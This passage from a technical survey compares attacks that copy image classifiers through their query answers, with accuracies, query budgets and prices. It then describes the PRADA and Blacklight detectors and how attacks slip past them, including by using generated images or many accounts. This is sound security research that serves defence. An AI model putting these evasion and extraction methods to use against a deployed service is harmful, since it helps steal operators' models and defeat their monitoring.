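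Sanyal and colleagues tried three sources for the prior. One was a set of 50,000 computer-drawn pictures of overlapping shapes, such as circles and triangles. The other two were sets of CIFAR-100 photographs, one with 10 classes and one with 40, none of which appear in CIFAR-10. The table gives the copies' accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Victim and its accuracy | Drawn shapes | Photographs, 10 classes | Photographs, 40 classes |
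|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, 95.59% | 84.51% | 85.53% | 92.06% |
| ResNet-18, 93.83% | 85.92% | 83.37% | 90.51% |
| AlexNet, 80.18% | 67.03% | 70.57% | 74.27% |

The copy of the second victim, trained on drawn shapes, reached 85.92% task accuracy, while ZSDB3KD reached 50.18% on a similar victim with 500 times as many queries. The accuracies of the second victim and its copy imply only that the two agreed on between 79.8% and 92.1% of test images.

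The shapes worked much worse when the victim had more classes. On a CIFAR-100 victim with 78.52% accuracy, the copy reached 43.56% with shapes and 72.83% with CIFAR-10 photographs, using 10 million queries each time. Yuan and colleagues object that even drawn shapes are a proxy dataset, so the method isn't entirely free of data.

The result also depended on the size of the shapes. Large shapes alone gave 80.34%, small shapes alone gave 56.30%, and both together gave 85.92%. An attacker without test images from the victim's task would struggle to know which set to use.

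Freezing the discriminator cut the copy's accuracy from 67.03% to 57.06% on the AlexNet victim with drawn shapes, and the generated images degenerated. The class-diversity loss added about six points. Varying its weight λ from 100 to 1,000 had little effect, with accuracy staying between 69.1% and 69.7% with the ten-class photographs.

The copy's architecture made a larger difference. For the ResNet-18 victim and the ten-class photographs, a small AlexNet copy reached 62.64% and a GoogLeNet copy reached 84.50%. An attacker doesn't need to know the victim's architecture but does need a copy with enough capacity.

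Sanyal and colleagues also trained a copy of the ResNet-34 victim using its probabilities. With drawn shapes, this copy reached 91.24% accuracy, compared with 84.51% from labels alone. It also used 20 million queries instead of 8 million, so the difference isn't due to the probabilities alone, although the label-only attack's accuracy levelled off within 8 million queries in a related test.

### Copying robustness as well as accuracy

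Yuan and colleagues use their high-entropy inputs to copy a harder target, a victim that resists adversarial examples. A copy can match such a victim on ordinary images but lack its resistance, which depends on how far the decision boundary lies from each image. Their method, DFHL-RS, uses no natural images or drawn shapes.

The attack runs for 300 rounds. In each round, the attacker assigns random classes to a batch of 256 images and trains the generator until the copy tends to classify the images that way. The generator's loss combines this classification error with the same class-diversity loss as DFMS-HL. The attacker then saves the batch, having used no queries in this stage.

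Next, the attacker trains the copy for 500 steps. In each step, the attacker draws 256 saved images from any round so far, distorts them with rotations, flips and noise, and then alters them to raise the entropy of the copy's predictions. The attacker queries the victim with the altered images and trains the copy on the victim's labels. Reusing old images keeps the copy from forgetting what it learned in earlier rounds.

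The attacker makes 300 × 500 × 256, or 38.4 million, queries from only 76,800 generated images, so it queries an average of 500 altered versions of each image.

The next table compares the copies with a ResNet-18 victim trained on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is the share of images a model labels correctly after AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, changes each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels.

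| Model | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 82.57% | 47.91% |
| BEST, with real images | 67.31% | 28.33% |
| Generated images, adversarial training of the copy | 36.15% | 11.43% |
| Generated images, changed into adversarial examples | 67.78% | 27.89% |
| Generated images, equal-probability inputs | 74.24% | 34.41% |
| DFHL-RS | 77.86% | 39.51% |

The DFHL-RS copy learned much of the victim's robustness from labels near its own boundary, without training on adversarial examples. It did far better than the copy that was trained adversarially. The comparison doesn't include a copy trained normally on the unmodified generated images, so it doesn't show how much the search for high entropy added.

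The gap between victim and copy was wider for a larger victim, a WideResNet with 86.48% accuracy and 52.14% robust accuracy. Its copy reached 77.75% accuracy and 36.55% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a copy of a victim with 56.76% accuracy reached 51.94%.

Robustness also made the copy more useful for attacking the victim. Adversarial examples built on the DFHL-RS copy, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels, fooled the CIFAR-10 victim 24.6% of the time, compared with 14.5% for those built on a DFMS-HL copy. The same attack succeeded 31.3% of the time with full access to the victim.

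When Yuan and colleagues halved the number of queries by halving the batch size, accuracy fell by about two points and robust accuracy by about three. When they halved the number of rounds or training steps instead, accuracy fell by about four points and robust accuracy by between four and five. They give the smaller drops as the effect of halving the number of queries.

### Spreading queries along the copy's boundary

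Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024) aim for far fewer queries in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*. They argue that earlier generators produce too many images that the copy already labels with confidence. The victim usually gives these images the same label, so its answer changes the copy little. Their method, QEDG, looks for inputs that the copy and the victim label differently.

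The attacker can't tell which inputs are disputed before querying them, so the generator's loss serves as a guess:

L_G = L_clf + 5 L_harm + 0.7 L_div.

The first term, L_clf, steers each image towards an assigned class. The second, the harmony loss, is the variance of the copy's class probabilities, and it pushes images towards the copy's boundary. The third, the diversity loss, pushes images of the same class apart.

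The harmony loss draws images towards points where many classes meet more than towards borders between two classes. With four classes, the variance of an image's class probabilities is 0.1875 when all the probability is on one class, 0.0625 when it is split evenly between two, and zero when it is split evenly among all four. The diversity loss counteracts this by spreading images along the borders.

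QEDG also gets several training examples from one query. If the copy and the victim give an image the same label, the attacker flips or rotates the image and reuses the label without querying the victim again. Pei and colleagues found that these changes rarely altered the victim's label for such images. DFHL-RS instead queries the victim after each distortion, which avoids wrong labels but requires more queries.

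They tested each combination of the three additions on CIFAR-10:

| Additions used | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Harmony loss only | 23.1% |
| Free augmentation only | 31.9% |
| Diversity loss only | 40.8% |
| Harmony loss and free augmentation | 31.2% |
| Harmony and diversity losses | 38.8% |
| Diversity loss and free augmentation | 41.9% |
| All three | 43.8% |

The diversity loss matters most. Adding the harmony loss, which favors inputs near the copy's decision boundary, reduced accuracy in two of the three comparisons and raised it by 1.9 points in the third.

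With all three additions, QEDG reached 80.2% accuracy on handwritten digits using 5,000 queries, 43.9% on CIFAR-10 using 30,000, and 22.3% on CIFAR-100 using 200,000. Pei and colleagues also report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance. The CIFAR-10 copy's kappa of 39.45% corresponds to ordinary agreement of about 45.5% if the classes are equally common.

In their tests, QEDG beat five rivals that used more queries, including DFHL-RS, which reached 34.8% on CIFAR-10 with a million. That is a small fraction of the 38.4 million DFHL-RS was designed to use. The published CIFAR-10 results cover very different budgets:

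| Method | Victim | Queries | Copy's accuracy | Price at $0.0001 a query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEDG | ResNet-34 | 30,000 | 43.9% | $3 |
| DFMS-HL, drawn shapes | ResNet-34 | 8 million | 84.5% | $800 |
| DFHL-RS | ResNet-18, hardened | 38.4 million | 77.9% | $3,840 |
| ZSDB3KD | ResNet-18 | 4 billion | 50.2% | $400,000 |

The methods were tested on different victim models, so the table can't be used to rank them. But QEDG's savings came with a much less accurate copy than that of DFMS-HL, which was already cheap at this price.

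Pei and colleagues also tested a digit classifier hosted on Microsoft's Azure service, which doesn't disclose the classifier's architecture or parameters. QEDG used 20,000 queries to produce a copy about as accurate as the one DFTA, the strongest competing method on CIFAR-10, produced with 100,000 queries.

The QEDG paper's own results give reason to doubt its use of success in fooling the victim as further evidence that the boundaries match. On CIFAR-10, one rival method's copy was 11.9% accurate, barely better than guessing. Adversarial examples built on that copy with a simple one-step attack fooled the victim 58.6% of the time, compared with 73.0% for QEDG's copy. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 32 brightness levels, which is enough to mislead many classifiers without an accurate copy.

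### When the victim also returns its confidence

Biton Dor and Mirsky's method, BAM, starts with random inputs and improves them by evolutionary search. For CIFAR-10, the attacker queries all 20,000 inputs in each generation, keeps the 6,000 for which the victim's highest class probability is lowest, and adds random noise to those to make the next generation. After about 40 generations, the attacker trains the copy on every input queried. Biton Dor and Mirsky report needing 10 to 600 times fewer queries than earlier attacks.

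This selection uses the victim's confidence, so BAM isn't a label-only attack. It needs at least level S2, the top label and its probability. Biton Dor and Mirsky call their setting "strict black-box", meaning that the attacker knows nothing about the training data. With hard labels, an attacker couldn't rank the 20,000 inputs by confidence. Measuring each input's distance to the boundary along a single line instead would take about 20 queries per input and raise the CIFAR-10 total from 820,000 queries to around 16 million.

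| Data | BAM: queries | BAM: copy's accuracy | DFME: queries | DFME: copy's accuracy | Black-Box Ripper: queries | Black-Box Ripper: copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.62 million | 86.3% | 10 million | 58.5% | 410 million | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.82 million | 74.6% | 10 million | 58% | 604 million | 71% |
| Monkey species | 1.41 million | 73.5% | 9.16 million | 61.7% | 86 million | 63% |

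The reductions in the table range from about 6-fold, against DFME on the monkey photographs, to about 740-fold, against Black-Box Ripper on CIFAR-10. They depend heavily on the method being compared and how well it ran. Sanyal and colleagues cite 88.1% for DFME on CIFAR-10, with a stronger victim and twice as many queries.

### Does the copy's boundary lead to the victim's?

BAM can find inputs near the victim's boundary because it has access to the victim's confidence. BEST, DFHL-RS and QEDG can only search near the copy's boundary, and an input there may be far from the victim's boundary. In the two-feature example, (4, 2) lies on the copy's boundary but is 2.68 units from the victim's.

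A query at (4, 2) is still useful for correcting the copy. The victim returns label 1 for inputs just above and just below this point, but the copy gives them different labels, so it is wrong about one of them. Random queries would reveal fewer errors as the copy improved. Once the copy agreed with the victim on 99% of inputs, only about one random query in a hundred would reveal an error.

The queries also have to be spread out. The two boundaries cross at (1, 2), and further queries along x₁ = 1 would never reveal that the copy's boundary is tilted wrongly, whereas queries along x₂ = 2 quickly would, because the victim returns label 0 to the left of (1, 2) and label 1 to the right. This fits the finding that QEDG's diversity loss helped much more than its harmony loss.

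Sampling at the victim's boundary doesn't always help much, even when an attacker can find it. Biton Dor and Mirsky compared BAM, which keeps low-confidence inputs, with a reversed version that kept the highest-confidence inputs and used the same number of queries. Low-confidence inputs gave a copy that was 12.4 points more accurate on clothing, 5.2 points on monkeys and only 1 point on CIFAR-10. In the first few generations, high-confidence inputs gave the better copy.

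The greatest risk of querying near the copy's boundary is missing a region where the copy is confidently wrong. Suppose the victim also returned label 0 whenever x₁ was above 10. A copy trained on inputs between 0 and 4 would have no boundary near x₁ = 10, so searching for uncertain inputs wouldn't lead the attacker there. Balancing the classes wouldn't help either, because both labels already appear elsewhere. The attacker has to query some inputs that the copy already classifies confidently to find the region.

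## Do synthetic inputs extract more per query than natural samples?

Whether synthetic inputs extract more per query depends on what the attacker already has and what the copy will be tested on. If the attacker has varied photographs and a pretrained network, and wants a copy that works on ordinary pictures, photographs probably extract more per query. Synthetic inputs are better for locating the boundary itself, and they are the only option for an attacker with no suitable pictures. Few experiments change only the input source, so the evidence is not clear-cut.

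### Copying a classifier with unrelated photographs

In *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) sent image classifiers 3.42 million photographs each from ImageNet and COCO, two public collections built for other purposes. They trained a copy of each classifier on the labels it returned, without using scores or the collections' own labels.

They also had a smaller set of pictures for each task, such as faces from a different database. They trained one network on these pictures with the correct labels and another on the same pictures with the victim's labels. The table gives each network's accuracy on test pictures from the task:

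| Task | Victim | Task pictures, correct labels | Task pictures, victim's labels | Unrelated photographs, victim's labels | Both sets, victim's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven facial expressions | 88.7% | 82.5% | 83.4% | 83.0% | 87.4% |
| Nine CIFAR-10 classes | 95.3% | 82.1% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Pedestrian crossings from above | 95.8% | 92.8% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| Microsoft's emotion service | 35.1% | – | 35.4% | 34.1% | 34.8% |

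On the CIFAR-10 classes, the copy trained on nominally unrelated photographs came within 1.3 points of the victim. Those photographs came from ImageNet and COCO, which contain many dogs, cats, birds and trucks, all of which are CIFAR-10 classes. The victim and the copy also used the same VGG-16 architecture, and both started from weights trained on ImageNet.

In the face results, the choice of natural samples greatly affected the number of queries needed. The task pictures gave about the same accuracy with 65,660 queries as the unrelated photographs did with 3.42 million. The 65,660 figure matches 980 photographs plus 66 altered versions of each, so even this set was mostly modified images.

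Labelling the larger set cost $342 at Microsoft's prices and took almost four days, while the smaller set cost $6.57 and took under two hours. But the service was right on only 35.1% of the test faces, so even a close copy of it would have limited value.

Balancing the classes helped the generator-based attack by Sanyal and colleagues, but Correia-Silva and colleagues saw no benefit when they tried to match the victim's class proportions. They had to discard over 40% of the images to do this, and they suggest that the smaller number of images may have cancelled any gain.

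### Choosing which photographs to send

In *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019), the victim models returned a probability for every class, which gave the attacker more information per answer than a hard label would. The paper also tested shortened outputs. The attacker didn't know the training data, the architecture or even what the classes meant.

A copy trained on random photographs from a different distribution still performed well, even when its architecture differed from the victim's. Orekondy and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the attacker to choose photographs, rewarding it for useful choices. This saved queries in some settings. They estimate that a reasonable copy of an image-analysis service could cost as little as $30.

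The method's success depended on conditions that an attacker may not have. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) points out that the method assumes complete probability vectors and builds the copy on a public pretrained network. The survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) reports that the attack worked well when the copy's architecture differed from the victim's, as long as both were pretrained.

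Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, returned to hard labels and set a budget of 30,000 queries, which would cost $3 at the Amazon price quoted earlier. Their method, later known as ActiveThief, alternates between querying and retraining like the attacks in the previous section, but it selects inputs from a collection of public photographs instead of making new ones. The attacker runs the copy on the whole collection, which requires no queries to the victim, and uses the copy's predictions to choose the next batch to send to the victim.

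One of their selection strategies uses DeepFool, which searches for a small edit that changes an image's label. Running it on the copy can identify photographs close to the copy's boundary. The attacker gets some of the benefit of boundary-seeking queries without constructing an image, but can only choose from existing photographs.

Pal and colleagues report that, compared with uniform random noise, their method improved the copy's agreement with the victim by an average factor of 4.70 on image tasks and 2.11 on text tasks. Agreement can't exceed 100%, so the noise-trained copy must have agreed with the victim on at most 21% of inputs in at least one image task. The result shows that uniform noise is a poor source of queries for deep image classifiers, but it leaves open whether photographs beat synthetic inputs that an attacker chooses carefully.

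Similarly, when Orekondy and colleagues tried Tramèr and colleagues' noise-based approach on their victim models, the copies performed no better than chance.

### Why photographs can teach more

Photographs resemble the inputs people usually give the classifier. A random-pixel image can differ from every photograph in thousands of ways at once, so its label may reveal nothing about how the victim classifies dogs or trucks. Photographs can be useful even if they don't belong to any of the victim's classes. If a victim trained on vehicles and animals labels a picture of a chair "horse", that label still gives the copy some information about how the victim responds to legs and outlines.

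Pretraining adds to this advantage. A pretrained network already turns pixels into features such as textures and shapes. VGG-16 reduces each image to 4,096 features before its last layer. If a victim with nine classes had kept the pretrained layers and changed only the last one, an attacker with the same pretrained network would have to learn 36,873 parameters instead of more than 130 million.

Correia-Silva and colleagues' victims were trained further than this, so the saving would be smaller. But the copy still started with much of what the victim had learned, and its features worked best on photographs. An attacker who trains a copy from random weights must also use the victim's labels to learn the features.

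### What synthetic inputs add, and where they fail

An attacker can place a synthetic input exactly where the label changes. This makes each query much more informative when the victim model is simple, as the earlier comparison of chosen queries with random examples showed.

An image classifier's boundary has many pieces, and each boundary point gives information about only one of them. Many of these pieces lie in parts of the input space that contain no photographs. An attacker can locate those pieces to any precision and still have a copy that performs poorly on photographs.

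In *Query Learning Can Work Poorly when a Human Oracle is Used* (1992), Baum and Lang asked people to label handwritten characters that a learner had synthesised to lie between two classes. People could not label them because the images were hybrids that didn't look like any real character.

A classifier never refuses in this way. It labels a hybrid character just as it does a clear one, and it normally gives the same label each time. That label is as good as any other for recovering the victim's parameters, but it may be nearly useless for making a useful copy, since nothing in the victim's training established what the hybrid should be.

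Labels for inputs unlike real images are also harder for a copy to predict. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli et al., 2022) mapped the decision regions of several networks and found that they differ away from real images, so networks that agree on photographs can disagree on other inputs. If the victim and the copy have different architectures, the copy will initially match the victim less often on these inputs, and the attacker has to use queries to correct it.

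Synthetic inputs don't have to be this strange, since a generator can learn to imitate real or drawn pictures, as Sanyal and colleagues' did.

### Runs on CIFAR-10

The table compares copies of CIFAR-10 classifiers. Most of the papers report accuracy but not agreement, so the agreement column gives the range allowed by the accuracies of the victim and its copy. If the victim is right on 95.6% of test images and the copy on 92.1%, they agree on between 88% and 96% of them.

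| Input source | Method | Victim and its accuracy | Output seen | Queries | Copy's accuracy | Agreement | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, imitating drawn shapes | DFMS-HL | ResNet-34, 95.6% | Label | 8 million | 84.5% | 80–89% | Group A |
| Generated, imitating house-number photographs | DFMS-HL | ResNet-34, 95.6% | Label | 8 million | 84.8% | 80–89% | Group A |
| Generated, imitating photographs from 10 classes | DFMS-HL | ResNet-34, 95.6% | Label | 8 million | 85.5% | 81–90% | Group A |
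| Generated, imitating photographs from 40 classes | DFMS-HL | ResNet-34, 95.6% | Label | 8 million | 92.1% | 88–96% | Group A |
| Generated, imitating drawn shapes | DFMS-HL | AlexNet, 82.5% | Label | 8 million | 65.7% | 48–83% | Group B |
| Generated, imitating photographs from 10 classes | DFMS-HL | AlexNet, 82.5% | Label | 8 million | 71.4% | 54–89% | Group B |
| Generated, imitating photographs from 40 classes | DFMS-HL | AlexNet, 82.5% | Label | 8 million | 76.0% | 59–94% | Group B |
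| Photographs from 10 classes | Knockoff Nets | AlexNet, 82.5% | Probabilities | Not given | 46.6% | 29–64% | Group B in part: more output, unknown budget |
| Photographs from 40 classes | Knockoff Nets | AlexNet, 82.5% | Probabilities | Not given | 65.7% | 48–83% | Group B in part: more output, unknown budget |
| Random pixels, selected and altered | BAM | AlexNet, 82.5% | Probabilities | 820,000 | 74.6% | 57–92% | None: more output, different copy architecture |
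| Generated near the copy's boundary | QEDG | ResNet-34 | Label | 30,000 | 43.9% | About 45.5% | None: much smaller budget |
| ImageNet and COCO photographs | Copycat CNN | VGG-16, 95.3% on nine classes | Label | 3.42 million | 94.0% | 89–99% | None: both networks pretrained, one class fewer |

Group A is the closest to a controlled experiment, because Sanyal and colleagues changed only the images that the generator imitated. The copy came within 3.5 points of the victim when the generator imitated photographs from 40 CIFAR-100 classes, but was 11.1 points behind when it imitated drawn shapes.

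However, the variety of the pictures probably mattered more than whether they were photographs. Photographs of house numbers gave almost the same accuracy as drawn shapes, and celebrity portraits gave 85.8% in another run. The 40 classes, by contrast, included furniture, flowers, trees and buildings.

Every run in group A used generated images for nearly all of its queries. These runs show that natural samples are good templates for synthetic ones, but they don't show that natural samples are better queries.

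The AlexNet runs come closer to answering that question. Sanyal and colleagues list results for Knockoff Nets using the same two sets of photographs that their own generator imitated. Copies trained on the generated images were more accurate, by 10 points for the 40-class set and 25 points for the 10-class set, even though the attacker saw only labels.

This advantage may come more from the supply of inputs than from the value of each query. CIFAR-100 has 500 training photographs per class, so the sets contained 20,000 and 5,000 photographs. Once an attacker has sent them all, it must alter them or make new ones to continue. The generator could keep producing inputs for 8 million queries, 400 times the size of the larger set. Moving from the larger set to the smaller one also reduced the generator's accuracy by only 5 points, compared with 19 for Knockoff Nets.

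Copycat CNN reached higher accuracy than any DFMS-HL run in the table with fewer than half the queries, but its copy started with ImageNet features. Its accuracy might fall well below 94% with an untrained copy, and DFMS-HL might rise above 92% if its copy also started with pretrained features.

*Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that the generator-based attacks MAZE and DFME require millions of queries, compared with thousands for Knockoff Nets. MAZE and DFME used many of their queries to estimate the victim's gradient, so these totals aren't a fair measure of how much information a synthetic image can provide, though they do show how many queries an attacker would have had to make.

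Recent papers don't settle the question. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a defence, states that attacks using slightly altered seed images aim to approximate the boundary, and so produce much less accurate copies than other attacks do. It cites early work for this and doesn't run the comparison. As a counterexample, Yuan and colleagues trained a copy of a hardened CIFAR-10 classifier on inputs near the copy's own boundary, and it came within five points of the victim's accuracy.

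*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) treats data-based and data-free extraction as separate families. The distinction is useful for describing attacks, but the two can overlap. GuidedRay, for example, builds synthetic inputs from photographs of the wanted class.

A fair test would give two attackers the same victim model, the same untrained copy and the same number of labels, with one attacker sending photographs and the other sending synthetic inputs. It would then repeat the comparison with a pretrained copy, since pretraining could change which attacker does better.

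### How the test inputs can reverse the ranking

Suppose the victim is again the classifier that returns label 1 if 2x₁ + x₂ > 4. In the natural samples, the two features are always equal, like the same height recorded in two different units and then rescaled. An attacker who sends only natural samples sees the label change at x₁ = 4/3 and builds copy A, which returns label 1 if x₁ > 4/3.

A second attacker sends synthetic inputs from the whole square between 0 and 4. This attacker gets the boundary's direction right but its position slightly wrong, and builds copy B, which returns label 1 if 2x₁ + x₂ > 4.4. The better copy depends on where they are tested:

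| Test inputs | Copy A, natural samples | Copy B, synthetic inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Natural samples, spread evenly from 0 to 4 | 100% | 96.7% |
| The whole square, spread evenly | 86.1% | 95.0% |
| Within 0.4 of the victim's boundary, measured along x₁ | 60% | 75% |

Copy A is perfect for someone who will only use natural samples, but copy B is better for learning how the victim weights the two features, because natural samples with equal features can't reveal those weights.

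These differences can be large in practice. Jagielski and colleagues' copies of a clothing classifier agreed with the original on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures but on only about 60% of random-pixel images. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) notes that the attacker behind the 93.4% figure had complete access to the training data and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), so even ideal natural samples left the copies unreliable on inputs unlike them.

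A recovered network can also agree with its victim on synthetic inputs but not on natural ones. Ito and colleagues' recovered networks agreed closely with their victims on Gaussian noise, but that alone doesn't show how well they would do on photographs.

High agreement on noise may also be easy to get. If a victim labels 95% of noise images "frog", a copy that always returns "frog" agrees with it on 95% of them. A paper that tests on noise should also report how often the victim returns each label.

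Agreement near the boundary is the hardest of these tests, because a small shift in the copy's boundary changes many labels there. Few extraction papers measure it directly. Many instead build adversarial examples against the copy and count how often the victim misclassifies them.

Biton Dor and Mirsky found that the more accurate of two copies can be worse for building adversarial examples against the victim. On clothing, they compared queries chosen for low confidence with an equal mixture of low- and high-confidence queries, using about 0.6 million queries for each. The copy trained on low-confidence queries was more accurate (86.3% vs. 83.2%), but adversarial examples built on the mixed copy fooled the victim more often (90.7% vs. 87.6%).

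They explain that an attack follows the copy's gradient on its way to the boundary, so the copy also needs to be right in regions where the victim is confident. On their other two datasets, however, the low-confidence copy did better on both measures.

If a copy matched the victim everywhere, the choice of test inputs would not matter. Jagielski and colleagues came close to this on small networks by using the victim's numerical outputs to recover its parameters directly. The recovered network agreed with the victim on every test sample, and every adversarial example built on it also worked on the victim.

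### Are the victim's labels worth having?

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran et al.) argues that most of extraction's apparent success comes from the attacker's data, which applies directly to natural samples. An attacker who has pictures like the victim's training data already has one of the most expensive things needed to build a classifier, and might do nearly as well by training a model without querying the victim.

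To measure what the victim's labels add, an experimenter has to train a second model on the same images with labels from another source. Correia-Silva and colleagues made this comparison using correct labels. Models trained on the victim's labels were more accurate by 0.9 points on faces, 2.1 on pedestrian crossings and 7.9 on the CIFAR-10 classes.

The gain on CIFAR-10 is surprising because the two training sets differed only where the victim's label was wrong. Correia-Silva and colleagues suggest that reproducing the victim's predictions, including its mistakes, may matter more than having correct labels. Their task pictures came from a different collection than the test pictures, so the victim's labels may also have contained information about CIFAR-10 that the correct labels lacked.

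Their test on Microsoft's service supports the objection much more strongly. A copy trained on the face pictures with the service's labels reached 35.4% accuracy, while a model trained on the same pictures with their correct labels had reached 82.5% on the same test set. An attacker who already had the correct labels would have lost 47 points by training on the service's labels instead.

One reply is that many attackers have pictures but no labels. They can use the victim model instead of human annotators, at a hundredth of a cent per picture in the Microsoft example. This saves more when labeling takes expertise, as with medical scans, than when anyone can do it, as with photos of dogs.

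Attacks that use no pictures of the victim's classes also count against Shafran and colleagues' point. Sanyal and colleagues' copy reached 92.1% using the victim's labels and pictures from other classes, such as plates and roses. Without those labels, the pictures could not have trained a classifier of cats and trucks. The point still has some force, because CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 contain small photographs drawn from the same larger collection. The drawn shapes are stronger evidence against it, at least for victims with only ten classes.

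Jagielski and colleagues tested a victim network trained on a billion images, a dataset few attackers could match. Using its answers reduced the error rate of the attacker's own model by 10%, a modest gain compared with the difference in training data.

The objection is weakest when the attacker wants a model that agrees with the victim even where the victim is wrong. Correct labels don't reveal those errors, so someone preparing adversarial examples or studying how a lender treats unusual applicants has to query the victim.

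Many experiments still give the attacker the kind of data that Shafran and colleagues had in mind. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) splits each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for the attack and 20% for testing. The attacker therefore starts with a third as much data as the victim was trained on, drawn from the same source.

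## Can an operator detect or blunt boundary-seeking queries?

An operator can detect many boundary-seeking queries and make other attacks take more work, but no known defence stops every kind of extraction. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) recovered weights from numerical outputs. They named detecting the attack, adding noise and returning only the label as promising defences, any of which would have broken their attack. Returning only the label no longer rules out weight recovery, since Ito and colleagues have recovered small networks from labels alone.

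### What gives the queries away

Bisection produces a distinctive pattern of queries, in which the inputs lie on one straight line, the gap between them halves each time, and the labels keep switching. In the six-query example, the labels were 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. An ordinary loan customer has little reason to send twenty almost identical applications, especially when about half are refused.

Searches for the smallest edit that changes the label are even easier to spot, because they send hundreds or thousands of queries around one point. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) found that consecutive images in such attacks were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of photographs.

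An operator could look for straight lines or switching labels directly. The two detectors described below look instead for unusual distances and for near-duplicates.

### PRADA's test on distances

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) observe in *PRADA* that distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a bell curve, and they expect distances between an honest client's queries to do the same. Papernot and colleagues' method breaks this pattern because it moves every pixel value by the same amount. With a step of 0.1 on a 784-pixel image, most new images lie about 2.8 from their source image, so the distances cluster around that value.

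PRADA compares each new query with the client's earlier queries that received the same label, and records the distance to the nearest one. To save memory, it compares against a subset of those queries that are well spread out. Once it has more than 100 distances, it drops extreme values and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

W = (Σ aᵢd₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ(dᵢ − d̄)².

Here d₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, d̄ is the average distance, and the constants aᵢ are derived from the normal distribution. W is close to 1 when the distances are normally distributed and lower when they aren't. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold δ.

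Juuti and colleagues tested it on classifiers of handwritten digits and road signs. T-RND and COLOR are extraction attacks of their own design.

| Classifier | δ | False alarms | Tramèr et al., line searches | Papernot et al. | T-RND | COLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 queries | 120 | 130 | not tested |
| Road signs | 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Road signs | 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
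| Road signs | 0.94 | 0.1% | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of 50-query blocks from simulated honest clients that triggered an alarm. At a rate of 0.6%, an honest client who sends 6,000 queries would set off 0.7 alarms on average. The 0.1% figure excludes a simulated car that photographs each sign repeatedly as it approaches. Those pictures are naturally close together, and at δ = 0.94 they caused many false alarms. Juuti and colleagues concede that PRADA may not be reliable enough for every service.

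The table also shows gaps in PRADA's detection. PRADA raised no alarm during the 5,000 random inputs that Tramèr and colleagues' attack sent before starting its line searches. Juuti and colleagues had used random-pixel images to simulate one of their honest clients. T-RND escaped at the lower thresholds because its large steps produced distances that happened to resemble those between real road signs.

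Generated images can also evade detection. *ES Attack* (2020) reports that PRADA flagged none of 300,000 synthetic digit images and was too slow to be practical for a commercial service. According to *D-ADD*, PRADA works well against attacks that mix seed images with altered versions of them, because distances differ between the two groups. An attack that uses only one kind of input doesn't produce that difference.

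### Blacklight's matching of fingerprints

Blacklight, the detector that Li and colleagues built, ignores the overall pattern and looks for any earlier query that nearly matches the new one. For a small colour photograph, it works as follows:

1. Round each of the 3,072 pixel values to a multiple of 50 brightness levels.
2. Slide a window of 20 values along the image, one value at a time, which gives 3,053 overlapping windows.
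3. Combine each window with a secret value and hash it, which turns it into a number that reveals nothing about the pixels.
4. Keep 50 of these numbers, chosen by size, as the image's fingerprint.
5. Flag the query if more than 25 of the 50 also appear in one stored fingerprint.

A change to one rounded value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 windows, so on average it takes about three such changes to replace one number in the fingerprint. About nine in ten of HopSkipJump's default probes would be too small to change any rounded value.

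Bisection between two unrelated photographs becomes visible after a few steps. If their pixel values differ by 64 levels on average, the fifth and sixth queries differ by one level. About 2% of values then cross a rounding edge, and roughly two-thirds of the windows stay intact, which is enough for a match. This rough estimate fits the results for HopSkipJump, which begins with a bisection:

| Attack | CIFAR-10: queries to first alarm | CIFAR-10: queries flagged | ImageNet: queries to first alarm | ImageNet: queries flagged |
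|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6 | 96.4% | 7 | 98.3% |
| Boundary Attack | 28 | 68.8% | 48 | 94.9% |

When the server rejected every flagged query, neither attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Blacklight wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images, though lowering the match threshold from 25 to 15 raised that rate to 0.74% on CIFAR-10. False alarms could be much more common in a real service, because the test images were all different, and a customer who resends a photograph after a lost connection produces an exact match.

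Blacklight looks for near-duplicate queries, so it should find little to flag in an attack that sends a different generated image each time, or a collection of unrelated photographs. Li and colleagues didn't test it against attacks that train a copy of the classifier, arguing that those attacks succeed less often and that other defences exist. They also didn't test it against weight recovery, which a detector like Blacklight should easily catch because it sends hundreds of thousands of queries around each dual point.

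### Many accounts, and the limits of watching

PRADA examines each client separately and needs more than 100 distances before it runs its test. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can avoid detection by spreading queries across enough accounts. This is realistic for an attack of 1,600 queries, which would need 16 accounts at 100 queries each, but not for the largest attacks. At the same rate, the 5.3 billion queries that Ito and colleagues used on their smaller networks would need 53 million accounts.

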